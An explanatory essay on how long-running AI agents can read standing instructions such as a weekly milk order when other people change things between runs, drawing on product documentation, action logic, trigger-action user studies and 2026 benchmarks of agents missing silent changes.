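# How Long-Running AI Agents Should Read Standing Instructions When Other People Also Act

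## What is a standing instruction, and what does it leave unsaid?

A standing instruction is one that a person gives once for someone else to follow on many later occasions. People have long given them to banks, cleaners and secretaries, for example to pay the rent on the first of the month or water the plants on Sundays, and they now give them to AI agents too. An agent here is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf in a home, an office or a computer system, for instance by placing orders, switching devices on or off, or sending messages. The instruction-giver is the person who gave the standing instruction, and a run is each occasion on which the agent wakes and carries it out.

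A long-running agent stays in service for days or months and acts on many separate occasions, though it can be idle for most of that time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, defines them by persistence, whether or not they run continuously. It calls an agent always-on if preferences, open commitments, permissions or past results that it kept from earlier occasions can shape what it does next.

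The instruction-giver writes a standing instruction once, and the agent acts on it many times afterward. Between runs, other people buy milk, flip switches and make phone calls. An "other actor" is any person or system, apart from the agent, that can change the things the instruction is about. Standing instructions rarely mention other actors, so it is often unclear what the agent should do once another actor has changed something.

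### How a recurring task works

In current products, a standing instruction is saved text with a trigger. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, saves the user's prompt as the task's instructions and runs them on the schedule the user chose, according to its documentation, *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* divides a standing instruction into a task (what the user wants), a schedule (when it should happen) and an optional skill (reusable directions for how to do it).

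Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes how one agent scheduler works. Every 60 seconds, the scheduler takes a lock so that two passes cannot overlap, then loads its list of jobs. It picks out the jobs whose next run time has passed, marks each one as running, and opens a new agent session for it with no conversation history. This means no agent is monitoring the fridge between runs.

An agent can start work in response to an event as well as at a set time. Gemini Spark has monitors that start a task when a matching email arrives or when something happens in a topic the user follows. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks triggered by activity in Gmail, the messaging service Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub. Other agents wake at intervals and decide whether anything needs doing. The agent program OpenClaw does this every 30 minutes by default, and its *Heartbeat migration*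 tells users to have the agent return the code NO_REPLY when it has nothing to report. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the /loop command can let the agent choose when to check next, between one minute and one hour later, based on what it last observed. Anthropic makes these recurring tasks expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten one can run.

A Friday trigger fires on Friday whether or not there is milk in the house. An event trigger does respond to what happens, but only if it sends an event, and a phone call between a colleague and a client usually doesn't.

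Runs can also come late. Claude Code's desktop version skips a scheduled run if the computer is asleep. When the computer wakes, it starts one catch-up run for the most recent run missed in the past seven days. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9am may therefore run at 11pm, and advises users to write a guardrail into the prompt if timing matters, such as "If it's after 5pm, skip the review". That guardrail addresses the time of day, but a delay also gives other people more time to deal with the matter first.

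Agents differ in what they carry over from one run to the next, sometimes within one product. Claude Code's desktop and cloud tasks start a new session each time. One of Microsoft's Azure agents starts a new conversation thread for each run but can draw on a separate memory. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, users can choose an isolated job, which gets a fresh transcript on every run, or a job in a named session, which keeps its context and so suits a daily summary that builds on the day before. Any OpenClaw job can also have a "scratch", a private note that the agent reads and may update during the run. Manus' *Introducing Scheduled Tasks 2.0* describes a similar option, added because each run in the earlier version could become a separate task, so users had to hunt for old results and rebuild the context by hand. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can use information from previous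 runs and stop when they meet a defined end condition.

An agent needs a record of its last run to tell whether anything has changed since, but it may trust that record too much. One risk of persistence that Ding and colleagues list is that stale memory can override fresh observation when nothing marks the memory as expired.

What the agent can see on each run depends on its connections and set-up. Gemini Spark can draw on connected apps, past chats, the user's location and websites where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. A Claude Code task on the user's own machine works by default on the folder as it stands, including uncommitted edits (those not yet saved to the project's recorded history). The cloud version clones the repository afresh on each run and starts from its default branch, according to Anthropic,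 so it cannot see a colleague's half-finished fix on a laptop. The instruction can also specify what the agent should check. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* gives a sample prompt for daily meeting briefs that tells the agent to use "that day's meetings and the latest relevant emails" on each run. Without a phrase like this, the agent has to infer how much to look up again.

Often nobody is available to supply what an instruction leaves out. OpenClaw treats its isolated runs as unattended, with no one to clarify or approve anything. Claude Code's cloud tasks have no approval prompts during a run, and Manus lets users turn off confirmations for workflows they trust. Other agents stop and ask before certain steps. The agent in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) keeps working after the user closes the app, but checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase. ChatGPT may pause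 a task until the user approves a message or a change to outside data. Google asks for confirmation in similar cases, and warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

An approval prompt goes to the instruction-giver, so it helps only if that person knows what has happened. They may know no more than the agent about what a housemate bought on the way home, and the housemate may not know that the standing instruction exists. Claude Code's cloud tasks belong to one person's account, and teammates do not share them. ChatGPT users can share a task, but the recipient gets a separate copy that runs under their own account, without the creator's chat history or earlier results. If two people in one flat each schedule a copy of the same milk order, each agent has to account for another agent following the same instruction.

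### Three examples

Three cases will recur from here on.

- "Order two litres of milk every Friday." A housemate has already bought two litres.
- "Turn off the porch light at 11 every night." A housemate switched it on at 10:55.
- "Every Monday, remind each client whose invoice is unpaid." A colleague has agreed an extension with one client by phone, and the spreadsheet still says unpaid.

Each case contains an intervening change, meaning a change that another actor made after the instruction was given or since the agent's last run. It is also a silent change, because nobody tells the agent about it. The cases differ in how much the agent could find out for itself.

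Suppose the agent orders milk through the household's account with an online grocer. The order history shows any milk the housemate bought through the same account, but if the housemate paid cash at the corner shop, the only evidence is the milk in the fridge, which few agents can check.

The porch light is connected, so the agent can see at 11 that it is on. The agent would expect this on any ordinary night, which is why the instruction exists. The reading is the same whether the light has been on since dusk because everyone forgot it or someone turned it on five minutes ago for an arriving guest. To tell these cases apart, the agent would need a log of when the light was switched on, and preferably who did it.

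The spreadsheet correctly shows that the client has not paid. The instruction is to send a reminder to each client whose invoice is unpaid, which includes this one. But the extension changed when the money is due, and the only record of it is in the memories of the two people who spoke on the phone.

All three sentences are clear enough, and each names an action, an object and a time. They leave out the action's purpose, whether it counts if someone else does it, how long the arrangement should last, and what should happen on an unusual night or Monday. The person giving the instruction probably wasn't thinking about any of this, which is partly why the same sentence can be read in several ways once someone else has acted.

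### Four kinds of intervening change

It helps to sort these changes by what they do to the job.

Sometimes the job is already done, as when the housemate has bought two litres. It may also be only partly done, if the housemate bought one litre, or bought two and has drunk most of one by Friday.

Sometimes another actor has undone the agent's work. For example, last night's run left the porch light off, and the housemate has since turned it on. The reversal is clearer if the housemate turns the light on at 11:10, minutes after tonight's run turned it off, and the agent finds it on at its half-hourly check at 11:30. The housemate may have done this on purpose or hit the switch by accident.

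A third possibility is that the object still exists but is no longer quite what the instruction-giver had in mind. For example, a colleague might replace an invoice with a corrected one for a smaller sum, or a housemate might edit the saved shopping list so that "milk" now points to an oat drink. The agent can still carry out the instruction without any error message, but it will send a reminder for the wrong amount or buy a carton that the instruction-giver won't drink.

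Finally, the reason for the job may have gone. In the invoice case, there is no longer any point in chasing this client this Monday, even though nobody has paid the bill, reversed a reminder or edited the invoice. The same is true of the milk order if the whole household goes on holiday for two weeks.

These categories overlap. A client who pays half an invoice has done part of the job and also changed the object. If the housemate turned on the porch light for a late guest, that undid the agent's work and also removed the reason for keeping the porch dark that night. The categories are still useful because different kinds of change tend to leave different evidence. The right sensor or record could show that someone has bought milk or switched a light back on, even if agents often miss changes in plain view. But a reason can disappear without changing anything that a sensor or spreadsheet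 records.

### Two opposite errors

When other people act after an agent has received a standing instruction, one mistake the agent can make is to repeat or override what they did. It could buy milk that someone else has already bought, turn off a light left on so a guest could see the steps, or send a payment demand on Monday to a client who was told on Thursday that the money could wait.

The agent can also wrongly stand down. Standing down means leaving the instructed action undone on a given run because circumstances seem to have made it unnecessary or unwanted. Perhaps the housemate bought those two litres to make yoghurt, and there is none for breakfast. Perhaps the housemate switched on the porch light out of habit, and it stays on until morning. Or the agent might find an email that mentions an extension, miss that it concerns a different invoice, and fail to pursue a debt.

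Software engineers already guard against one kind of repetition, a scheduler running the same job twice. The lock in the Nous Research scheduler does this, as do the crash rules in OpenClaw's *How automations work*. If OpenClaw restarts and finds a recorded final result for a run, it restores that result instead of running the job again. A scheduled agent job that was cut off before it delivered anything may get one fresh retry, in which OpenClaw prompts the agent to reconcile what it had already done before continuing. Even then, OpenClaw does not guarantee that each interrupted action happens exactly once. These safeguards track only the agent's own runs, so they would not record a carton that the housemate bought for cash.

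A wrong decision to stand down is harder to notice than an unneeded action. A surplus order leaves cartons and a receipt, and an unwelcome reminder may well bring a reply from an annoyed client. When an agent wrongly stands down, people may discover the mistake only when they want the milk or count the money. The run history may not help much. In Claude Code's list of cloud runs, a green mark means that the session started and exited without an infrastructure error, and Anthropic cautions that the task itself may still have failed. An OpenClaw check that ends in NO_REPLY is silent by design, whether there was nothing to do or the agent misjudged the situation.

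Both errors can also repeat each time the instruction runs. If a housemate buys milk every Thursday and an agent orders it every Friday, the household has two spare litres a week until somebody speaks up. If an agent notes "client has an extension" without an end date, it may keep skipping that client every Monday long after the extension has run out.

An agent can easily avoid either error alone. If it carries out every run, it will never wrongly skip one, and if it skips a run at any sign that someone else is involved, it will seldom buy spare milk. A test that counted only one of these errors would give one of these crude policies a nearly perfect score.

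## What can the same sentence ask for once someone else has acted?

Someone who says "Order two litres of milk every Friday" could mean at least four different things. They may never have to decide which one as long as nobody else buys milk.

- Act reading: order two litres every Friday, whatever is in the fridge.
- Result reading: make sure there are two litres in the fridge on Friday, however they got there.
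- Upkeep reading: never let the household drop below two litres.
- Done-by-anyone reading: make sure that somebody, whether the agent or another person, buys two litres each week.

These names are not standard, but parts of the distinction are old and appear in the work on goals and the logic of action discussed below.

### The readings stated exactly

Number the runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let tₖ be the time of run k. Period k begins just after run k−1 and ends with run k. Write S(t) for "the wanted state holds at time t", and D(x, t) for "actor x performs the action at time t". Success then means:

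- Act: D(agent, tₖ) for every k.
- Result: S(tₖ) for every k, measured just after the run.
- Upkeep: S(t) at every time t while the instruction is in force.
- Done-by-anyone: for every k, D(x, t) for some actor x and some time t in period k.

The agent appears only in the act formula. The result and upkeep formulas include no person, so a housemate's milk counts as much as the agent's. The done-by-anyone formula requires an action, but anyone can perform it.

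The result reading and the done-by-anyone reading are easy to confuse because a housemate's shopping trip usually satisfies both. But suppose the housemate buys two litres of milk on Tuesday and the household finishes them by Thursday. On the result reading, the agent orders more on Friday because there is no milk left, while on the done-by-anyone reading it doesn't, because somebody has already bought this week's milk. The opposite happens if the household goes away for a few days and last week's cartons are still full. If nobody has bought milk this week, the agent orders some on the done-by-anyone reading but not on the result reading.

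The act reading is plainly right for some jobs, though it may look foolish in the milk case. If a father tells an agent to pay £50 into his daughter's savings every month, a £50 gift from her grandmother is no reason to skip his payment.

Under the result and upkeep readings, the agent must also decide what S is. For the porch light, it is clear enough that S means the light is off. For the invoice reminders, S could be that the client has had a reminder this week, that the client knows when the money is due, or that no payment is overdue. The choice affects how the agent would treat a client with an extension.

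The upkeep reading also affects when the agent needs to run. An agent that wakes only on Fridays can't keep two litres of milk in the fridge all week. It needs to check often, or have an event wake it when the milk runs low.

### A job that leaves no visible trace

In the milk example, an agent that could see into the fridge would know most of what it needed. It is harder to tell whether someone has already given a dose of medicine. Suppose a woman tells an agent that controls a pill dispenser to give her father one blood pressure tablet at 8 every morning. Her brother is staying the night, and at 7:30 he gives their father a tablet from a separate packet. At 8 the father looks the same as he would have without it, and today's compartment in the dispenser is still full.

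Under the act reading, the agent gives him a second tablet. The result reading doesn't help much, because the result is something like "enough of the drug is in his body", which a dispenser can't measure. The agent could treat an empty compartment as a sign that he has had his dose, but this morning the compartment is full although he has had it, and on another morning it might be empty because someone knocked the tablet onto the floor.

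The done-by-anyone reading suits this job best, but the agent can follow it only if it knows what happened. As with the porch light, it can't work that out from the present state alone, so it needs a record that the brother also writes to, or somebody to ask.

### What each reading prescribes

The table sets the readings against the four kinds of intervening change.

| Reading | Someone has already done the job | Someone has undone the agent's work | The object has changed | The reason has gone |
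|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Act anyway | Act at the next run, as usual | Act on whatever the words now refer to | Act |
| Result | Stand down if the state holds at the run; if it partly holds, make up the rest | Restore the state at the next run, if it is still undone then | Check the new object, and act if it falls short | Act if the state does not hold |
| Upkeep | Stand down for as long as the state lasts | Restore the state as soon as the agent notices, every time | Keep the new object in the wanted state | Go on restoring the state |
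| Done-by-anyone | Stand down until the next period | Do nothing more this period, since the agent has already acted | Act, unless someone has already acted on the new object | Act, unless someone has already done so |

The readings differ further when the job is half finished. If the housemate bought one litre and it is still there on Friday, the result reading requires one more litre, while the act reading requires two more. The done-by-anyone reading, taken strictly, also requires two more, because nobody has yet bought two litres.

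The readings differ most when someone undoes the agent's work. Say the agent turns the porch light off at 11 and a housemate turns it on again at 11:10. The agent would turn it off again that night only under the upkeep reading, and it would keep doing so as long as the housemate kept switching it on. Whether an agent should ever reverse another person's change is a separate question from what the sentence means.

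When the reason for an instruction no longer applies, choosing the right reading may not help. If a housemate turned the light on at 10:55 for a late guest, the agent turns it off at 11 under all four readings (assuming nobody had already switched it off that evening). The client who was given an extension by telephone also gets a reminder under nearly every reading. The exception is a result reading that takes the wanted state, S, from the purpose of the job. If S is "no payment is overdue", the extension makes S true for this client and the agent sends no reminder. But the instruction doesn't state this S, so the agent would have to infer it.

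### Why months of smooth service settle nothing

Even if an agent has ordered milk every Friday for a year and nobody has complained, it hasn't shown that it understands the instruction. This follows from the definitions alone.

Suppose a household's milk has always run out by the time of the agent's Friday run, so an order is needed every time. It never runs out early, so there is still milk between runs, and nobody else buys any. On the act reading, the agent orders because it orders every Friday. On the result reading, it orders because the fridge has no milk. On the upkeep reading, it orders because the milk has just run out. On the done-by-anyone reading, it orders because nobody else has. In each case, the year's log shows 52 orders on 52 Fridays.

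Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. In this household, the log has a probability of 1 under all four readings, so someone should consider each reading as likely after the last Friday as they did before the first.

We also can't tell from the log what the instruction-giver wanted. They were content all year, but they would have been content with an agent following any of the readings. They may not have formed a view, since they never had to choose.

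Three unusual weeks would be enough to tell the readings apart:

- The household is away and Friday comes with two full litres left over. An agent on the act or done-by-anyone reading orders anyway, while one on the result or upkeep reading doesn't.
- The milk spills on Wednesday. On the upkeep reading the agent orders that day, and on the others it waits for Friday.
- A housemate buys two litres on Thursday. Only on the act reading does the agent order more.

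No two readings give the same answers in all three weeks. A developer could stage these weeks in a test, but in ordinary use months may pass before one of them happens, and by then the agent is placing real orders.

### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

Researchers who build software agents have long distinguished achievement goals, where the agent tries to reach some state and is then finished, from maintenance goals, where it tries to keep a state true. The result reading amounts to a new achievement goal at each run, while the upkeep reading is a single maintenance goal that lasts as long as the instruction.

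These two types don't cover everything people want. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff observed in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* that much of the literature handled only a few types of goal, typically achievement goals and sometimes maintenance goals. They added richer types written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk proposed a combined "achieve and maintain" type in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, which would suit someone who wants the porch light turned off at 11 and kept off until morning.

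The same division applies to promises between agents. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* notes that research on commitments has concentrated on achievement, and considers an aircraft operator who wants an aircraft to stay fit to fly. A standing instruction is often closer to what that operator wants than to a single errand, even when it is worded as an errand.

Achievement and maintenance goals both describe states, so an agent built around them will tend to ignore who acted, whether or not its designer intended that. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes a clear example. Each program is an ordered list of rules, and each rule has a condition and an action. The agent scans the list from the top and follows the first rule whose condition is true. The top rule's condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. A milk program might read: if there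 are two litres, do nothing; if an order is on its way, wait; otherwise, order.

This design works well with housemates. When one of them fills the fridge, the top condition becomes true and the agent stops, even though nobody wrote a rule about housemates. The paper lists as a strength that such programs can benefit from lucky accidents and cope with outside events. The design works less well for the father's savings payments, because money from someone else shouldn't stop the agent. In the medicine case, the top condition would have to be "he has had today's tablet", but the dispenser's sensors can't detect this if the tablet came from another packet.

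### Who brought the state about

Philosophers use stit logic (short for "sees to it that") to distinguish between something being the case and someone having brought it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) describes the standard version, in which time is a tree of moments that branches toward the future and each complete path through the tree is a history. An agent usually can't select a single history, but it can rule some out by acting. Its options at a given moment therefore divide the histories through that moment into groups called choice cells, and to act is to choose a cell.

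There are two main definitions. Under the Chellas stit, named after the philosopher Brian Chellas, an agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in the cell it chose. The deliberative stit adds a negative condition, that φ is false on at least one history through that moment. If □φ means that φ is true on all of those histories, and so already settled, the relation between them is:

dstit φ ↔ (cstit φ ∧ ¬□φ)

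Suppose that on Friday the housemate's milk is in the fridge and nothing can remove it before breakfast. Under the Chellas definition, the agent sees to it that there is milk at breakfast whatever it does, even if it does nothing, so an instruction to see to it is trivial. Under the deliberative definition, the agent can't fulfil that instruction, even by ordering ten more litres, because there is milk at breakfast in every possible future.

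One solution is that the duty lapses. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) compares several versions of the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. On one version, an agent can be obliged to bring about only what is still unsettled and within its power to secure. The duty to provide breakfast milk would then end once the housemate's carton guaranteed that there would be milk, which matches the result reading, on which the agent stands down. A stricter version adds that the agent must be able to ensure that the obligation is violated. This seems to excuse the agent too easily in a shared home. An agent can't guarantee an empty fridge while a housemate is free to go shopping, so on this version it could never have had a duty to provide milk.

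None of this removes the duty on the act reading, where φ is "the agent places an order on Friday". That is still open however full the fridge is. On the done-by-anyone reading, φ is "someone buys this week's two litres", which the housemate's purchase has settled. The logic can't determine which φ the instruction-giver meant, but it shows that the dispute is about φ.

Stit logic is a rather awkward fit for the act reading in one respect, because stit theorists, as the encyclopedia notes, mostly don't treat actions as things in their own right. *Action Theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard 2018) divides the field along this line, into theories that identify an action with its result and theories that also study the means. The means can matter to the person giving the instruction. If the agent borrows two litres of milk from a neighbour, there is milk in the fridge, but the agent hasn't ordered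 any.

Work on the logic of rules makes a similar distinction. *Governing Governance* (2017), which offers a formal framework for analysing how institutions make rules, separates statements about what ought to be from statements about what ought to be done. It also describes an achievement obligation, which requires a state to come about before a deadline. The result reading is an achievement obligation with a new deadline every Friday, and the act reading concerns what ought to be done.

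### How people understand rules that run by themselves

The closest experiments on ordinary people concern trigger-action programming, in which users write rules of the form "if this happens, then do that" for their devices and online services. These rules are standing instructions to machines much simpler than today's agents. The experiments mostly tested how people understand the trigger (the "if" half) and seldom involved a second person, so they apply to the four readings only by analogy.

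Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, argued that earlier work had neglected two distinctions. A trigger can be an event, such as someone entering the kitchen, or a state, such as someone being in the kitchen. An action can be instantaneous (sending a message), extended (brewing coffee) or sustained (turning on a light that then stays on). In their two user studies, people interpreted the behaviour of rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a desired behaviour. Huang and Cakmak recommended changes to the interface of IFTTT, a popular service for such rules.

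In a doctoral thesis on how non-programmers understand these rules, Andrao illustrates the problem using a rule to switch on the light if someone is in the kitchen and it is dark outside. One reader expects the light to come on when a person walks in after dark, while another expects it to come on at nightfall, with the person already in the room. Neither expectation covers what should happen if that person then switches the light off and stays in the room.

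A machine can also act more often than the user intended. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, describe a rule that orders a pizza whenever the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop. The system checks the rule repeatedly and orders another pizza each time the user is still near the shop. This is a known bug in such rules. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of these bugs and showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of which had bugs. For most classes, the bug made it harder for people to predict what the rule would do.

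The study that comes nearest to an intervening change is by Zhang, He and colleagues, in *AutoTap* (2019). Their example is a user who wants the window closed while it is raining and writes "IF it begins to rain THEN close the window". This rule fails if someone opens the window by hand during the shower. The user wanted upkeep but wrote an instruction to act once. To get upkeep they need two rules, one for rain starting while the window is open and one for the window opening while it rains. AutoTap lets people state the condition they want and generates the rules itself. For the window, the condition is

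G(weather.raining → window.closed)

where G means "always".

Zhang and colleagues compared stating conditions with writing rules in a study of 78 people, each of whom attempted 7 of 14 household tasks. In all 14 tasks, a larger share of people succeeded by stating conditions than by writing rules, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In one task, a robot vacuum kept getting stuck on a curtain's drawstring when the curtains were open. Over 55% of those who stated a condition solved it, while under 5% of those who wrote rules supplied both of the rules it needed. The researchers caution that their tasks probably over-represent wishes that suit their tool. Still, the vacuum result suggests that an instruction to perform an action is weak evidence that the person wanted only the action.

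We can't conclude that people usually want upkeep. In an earlier survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices for statements that should hold "at all times", which invites upkeep answers. Even then, the answers depended on whether people saw examples. Simple statements that a device should always or never be in some state made up 40.6% of the answers from people who saw no examples, and 14.7% from people who saw four.

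Several later studies looked at whether better wording helps. Zancanaro and colleagues gave 30 students without programming experience six smart-home scenarios and asked what the rules would do. The students were right 79% of the time when the rules used "when" for events and "while" for states, and 64% of the time when the rules used "if" for both. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023), in *Language and Temporal Aspects*, had 11 people build rules while thinking aloud. They clearly understood "as soon as" to mean a single moment and "while" to mean a duration, but found "if" and "when" ambiguous.

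*Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, studied 85 non-programmers. According to the fuller account in Andrao's thesis, one task was to judge whether a rule's trigger was momentary (an event) or prolonged (a state), so guessing would give 50%. For events, people were right 93.8% of the time with "as soon as", 64.0% with "if" and only 42.8% with "when". For states, they were right 95.1% of the time with "while", 92.8% with "as long as" and 50.0% with "if". In a separate task, people preferred "when" to "if" for introducing events, even though "when" misled them more often. They chose it in 63% of direct comparisons with a plain verb such as "it rains", and in 75% with a form such as "it starts to rain".

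All of the wording studies used Italian rules that the researchers had at least partly written in advance. In both studies led by Andrao, the wording also indicated whether the result of an action should last, which is the point that matters most for the four readings. In every scenario about a state, the action began with "keep", as in "keep the umbrella open". The scenarios about events mostly had actions such as "close the window immediately". Participants never had to work out from a bare "close the window" whether it should stay closed. "Turn off the porch light at 11 every night" leaves that kind of question open, and a better conjunction before "11" would not resolve it.

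## How often do current agents notice that the world has changed?

An agent can't choose sensibly between the four readings unless it knows that something has changed. In 2026, several research teams built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) in which the agent's surroundings change while it works or between its working days. Agents often missed changes that nobody announced, and some that noticed a change still made the wrong decision.

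### Office work over several days

*ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models in April 2026 on 100 office tasks in fields such as insurance, hiring and property. Each task covers two to six simulated working days, with one session per day. The agent has files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet, and the test software changes some of these between sessions. The message that wakes the agent describes some of the changes. The others are silent, and make up about 47% of the changes in the average task.

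One task is a ¥1.2 million claim for fire damage, which the agent handles over six days. On the second day it must neither approve nor reject the claim, because the fire department hasn't yet sent its final report. On Wednesday 15 May, a warehouse sensor log and a new access-log entry appear, and the software overwrites the table of rates. No message mentions these changes, so an agent that noted the rates earlier may calculate the payment from old figures.

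A four-day car insurance task has a similar trap. On Thursday, the third day, the repair shop sends a revised quote and the claimant presses for quick approval. The technical report needed for the decision arrives only on Friday. One model, Kimi K2.5, approved the claim on Thursday, though it passed seven other checks that day on analysing the quote and spotting contradictions.

Meng and colleagues wrote 1,537 such checks, between 6 and 29 per task. Each is a small program that inspects the files, messages and records at the end of a day, and some count for more than others. A task's partial score is:

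score = (total weight of the checks passed) ÷ (total weight of all the checks)

Full success requires the agent to pass every check. An agent that passes 14 of 15 equally weighted checks gets a partial score of 93% but doesn't complete the task. Approving the car claim too early cut Kimi K2.5's partial score on that task from 58.1% to 48.8%, and that mistake alone would have been enough to fail the task.

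The table gives the results from April 2026. The last two columns are average partial scores on the 73 tasks that last exactly three days.

| Model | Partial score | Tasks fully completed | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14% | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20% | 80.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9% | 76.6 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.4 | 7% | 75.4 | 65.8 |
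| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 8% | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.2 | 5% | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0 | 0% | 57.2 | 51.2 |

A model can score 75 and still complete so few tasks because it must pass every check to complete one. An agent with an independent 75% chance of passing each of 15 checks would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. The best models completed a much larger share of tasks than that because their failures were concentrated in certain tasks. In project management, for example, every model scored below 44.

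The first outside change came on Day 2, when six of the seven models scored lower than on Day 1. Most recovered a little on Day 3 but stayed below their Day 1 scores. This pattern is consistent with outside changes making agents perform worse, but there was no version of the tasks without changes, so the Day 2 checks may simply have been harder.

Agents failed 178 of the 315 checks (56.5%) on whether they had dealt with a silent change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. The only other type of check with a similar failure rate was saving results to the right system, at 53.6%.

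The 56.5% figure needs some care because its 315 results come from only 45 different checks, each run on seven models. Meng and colleagues sorted the checks by name and left most of them in a general task-specific group, and some of those may also depend on silent changes. The checks also cover only what the agent left in the files and records, so an agent that saw the new rates but forgot to update the claim would get the same result as one that never saw them.

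### The same instruction in a changed and an unchanged world

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) added the missing comparison. Its setting is also closer to a standing instruction, because the agent receives the same instruction six times. Each task has one version in which the world stays the same throughout and another in which the software silently alters a database after the third run. For example, an agent may have to repay a friend for dinner using the friend's phone number. It looks up the number, finds the friend's payment account and remembers it, but the number later passes to someone else.

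They measured the effect of the change by subtracting one difference from another:

effect = (after − before, changed world) − (after − before, unchanged world)

On 700 of the tasks, an agent that reused its notes from earlier runs fell 60.0 points in the changed world, from 78.4% to 18.4%. In the unchanged world it gained 4.8 points, from 78.6% to 83.4%, so the change in the world accounted for a loss of 64.8 points. An agent that kept no notes and worked everything out afresh each time lost only 2.8 points.

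In all 1,260 cases where the note-keeping agent had stored an answer that the change made wrong, it gave the old answer. On tasks that required an action, it acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 runs after the change, for instance by paying a stranger. The agent without notes acted on the wrong target once.

This agent used a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a simple kind of memory that served as a baseline for Ren and Zhang's method. Their method rechecks the facts behind a stored answer before relying on it, and an agent using it succeeded 70.6% of the time after the change. The result shows that several successful runs can make the next one worse, but not that every agent with a memory will fail this badly. A household whose agent has ordered the right milk for months might reasonably trust it more while the agent's notes are going out of date.

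### Phones and homes that don't wait

In the two benchmarks above, changes happen between sessions. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which changes also happen while the agent is working. It runs on the team's platform for such tests, Agents Research Environments, whose clock keeps going while the model thinks. Messages arrive and contacts reply according to a schedule of events, some of which depend on earlier ones. A separate setting determines which events trigger a notification to the agent.

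People wrote 800 of the 1,120 scenarios, and the phone has 12 apps with 101 tools. A scoring program checks each action that changes something against a prepared list of required actions. The number of actions must also match, so an agent that sends the same message twice should fail.

The Adaptability scenarios in *Gaia2* are the most relevant here. In one from the conference slides, the agent schedules calls with Kaitlyn and Adelaide. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday, an hour after Adelaide's original slot. The agent has to remove the outdated entries and update the calendar and emails to match.

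GPT-5, set to reason at length, succeeded on 40.4% of the Adaptability scenarios, compared with 69.2% of those that only required a long series of actions. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking scored 42.1% on Adaptability. When Froger and colleagues added random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam, GPT-5 scored 35.4%. It scored zero in scenarios with deadlines because it thought too slowly, but 34.4% when they stopped counting its thinking time.

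These scores are old. A copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* saved in June 2026 has no submissions after September 2025. Other researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *DynaWeave* (2026) uses it to test models trained on changing tasks.

Gaia2 also makes the changes fairly easy to notice. By default the agent gets alerts about important events, and unlike most standing instructions, the one in the example above includes what to do if either person reschedules or cancels.

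*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 requests in a simulated home with 17 types of device. Half of the requests were impossible, such as turning on a heater that doesn't exist, and the agent had to explain why. Scheduling was the hardest part. GPT-5.1 carried out 86% of the possible direct commands, such as setting a fan to a given speed. It succeeded on 60% of requests to do something at a set time, 72% of requests to act when another device finished, and 56% of requests to run two devices on a joint timetable. GPT-4.1 scored 84% on direct commands and 50%, 46% and 34% on the three kinds of scheduling. Both models are from 2025.

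One cause was a lack of feedback. After a bad direct command, the agent sees an error message and can try again, and more than 40% of the successful direct-command episodes involved such a recovery. With a scheduled command, the system confirms only that it has saved the schedule. If the command fails later, the agent isn't told. When Seo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that its scheduled commands had failed, it fixed the problem in 55–67% of cases. Only asking it to review its schedule helped much less.

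SimuHome provides little evidence about intervening changes, however, because nobody else lives in the home. Its scheduled commands also run without the agent checking the home again. By contrast, many of the products described earlier start a new agent session at each run, so an agent told to turn off the porch light at 11 can at least check the light then.

### Noticing a change and deciding what to do about it

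An agent might miss a change, or see it and draw the wrong conclusion. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) separated these two failures. It tested nine models, several of them from mid-2026, on planning tasks in six simulated cities. In one example, the agent arranges dinner for a group. While it is planning, the restaurant that fits everyone's needs becomes unavailable and another extends its opening hours.

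For 149 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues made versions with the same request and starting conditions. They ran three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, under four conditions. Their average success was:

- 21.9% when nothing changed
- 16.3% when things changed and the agent received every update it needed
- 7.2% when the agent had to find the updates itself
- 5.4% when it had to find them among unrelated changes.

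The biggest drop in success came from the agent having to find the updates. But success also fell by more than five points when the agent received the updates, so better notifications wouldn't solve the whole problem.

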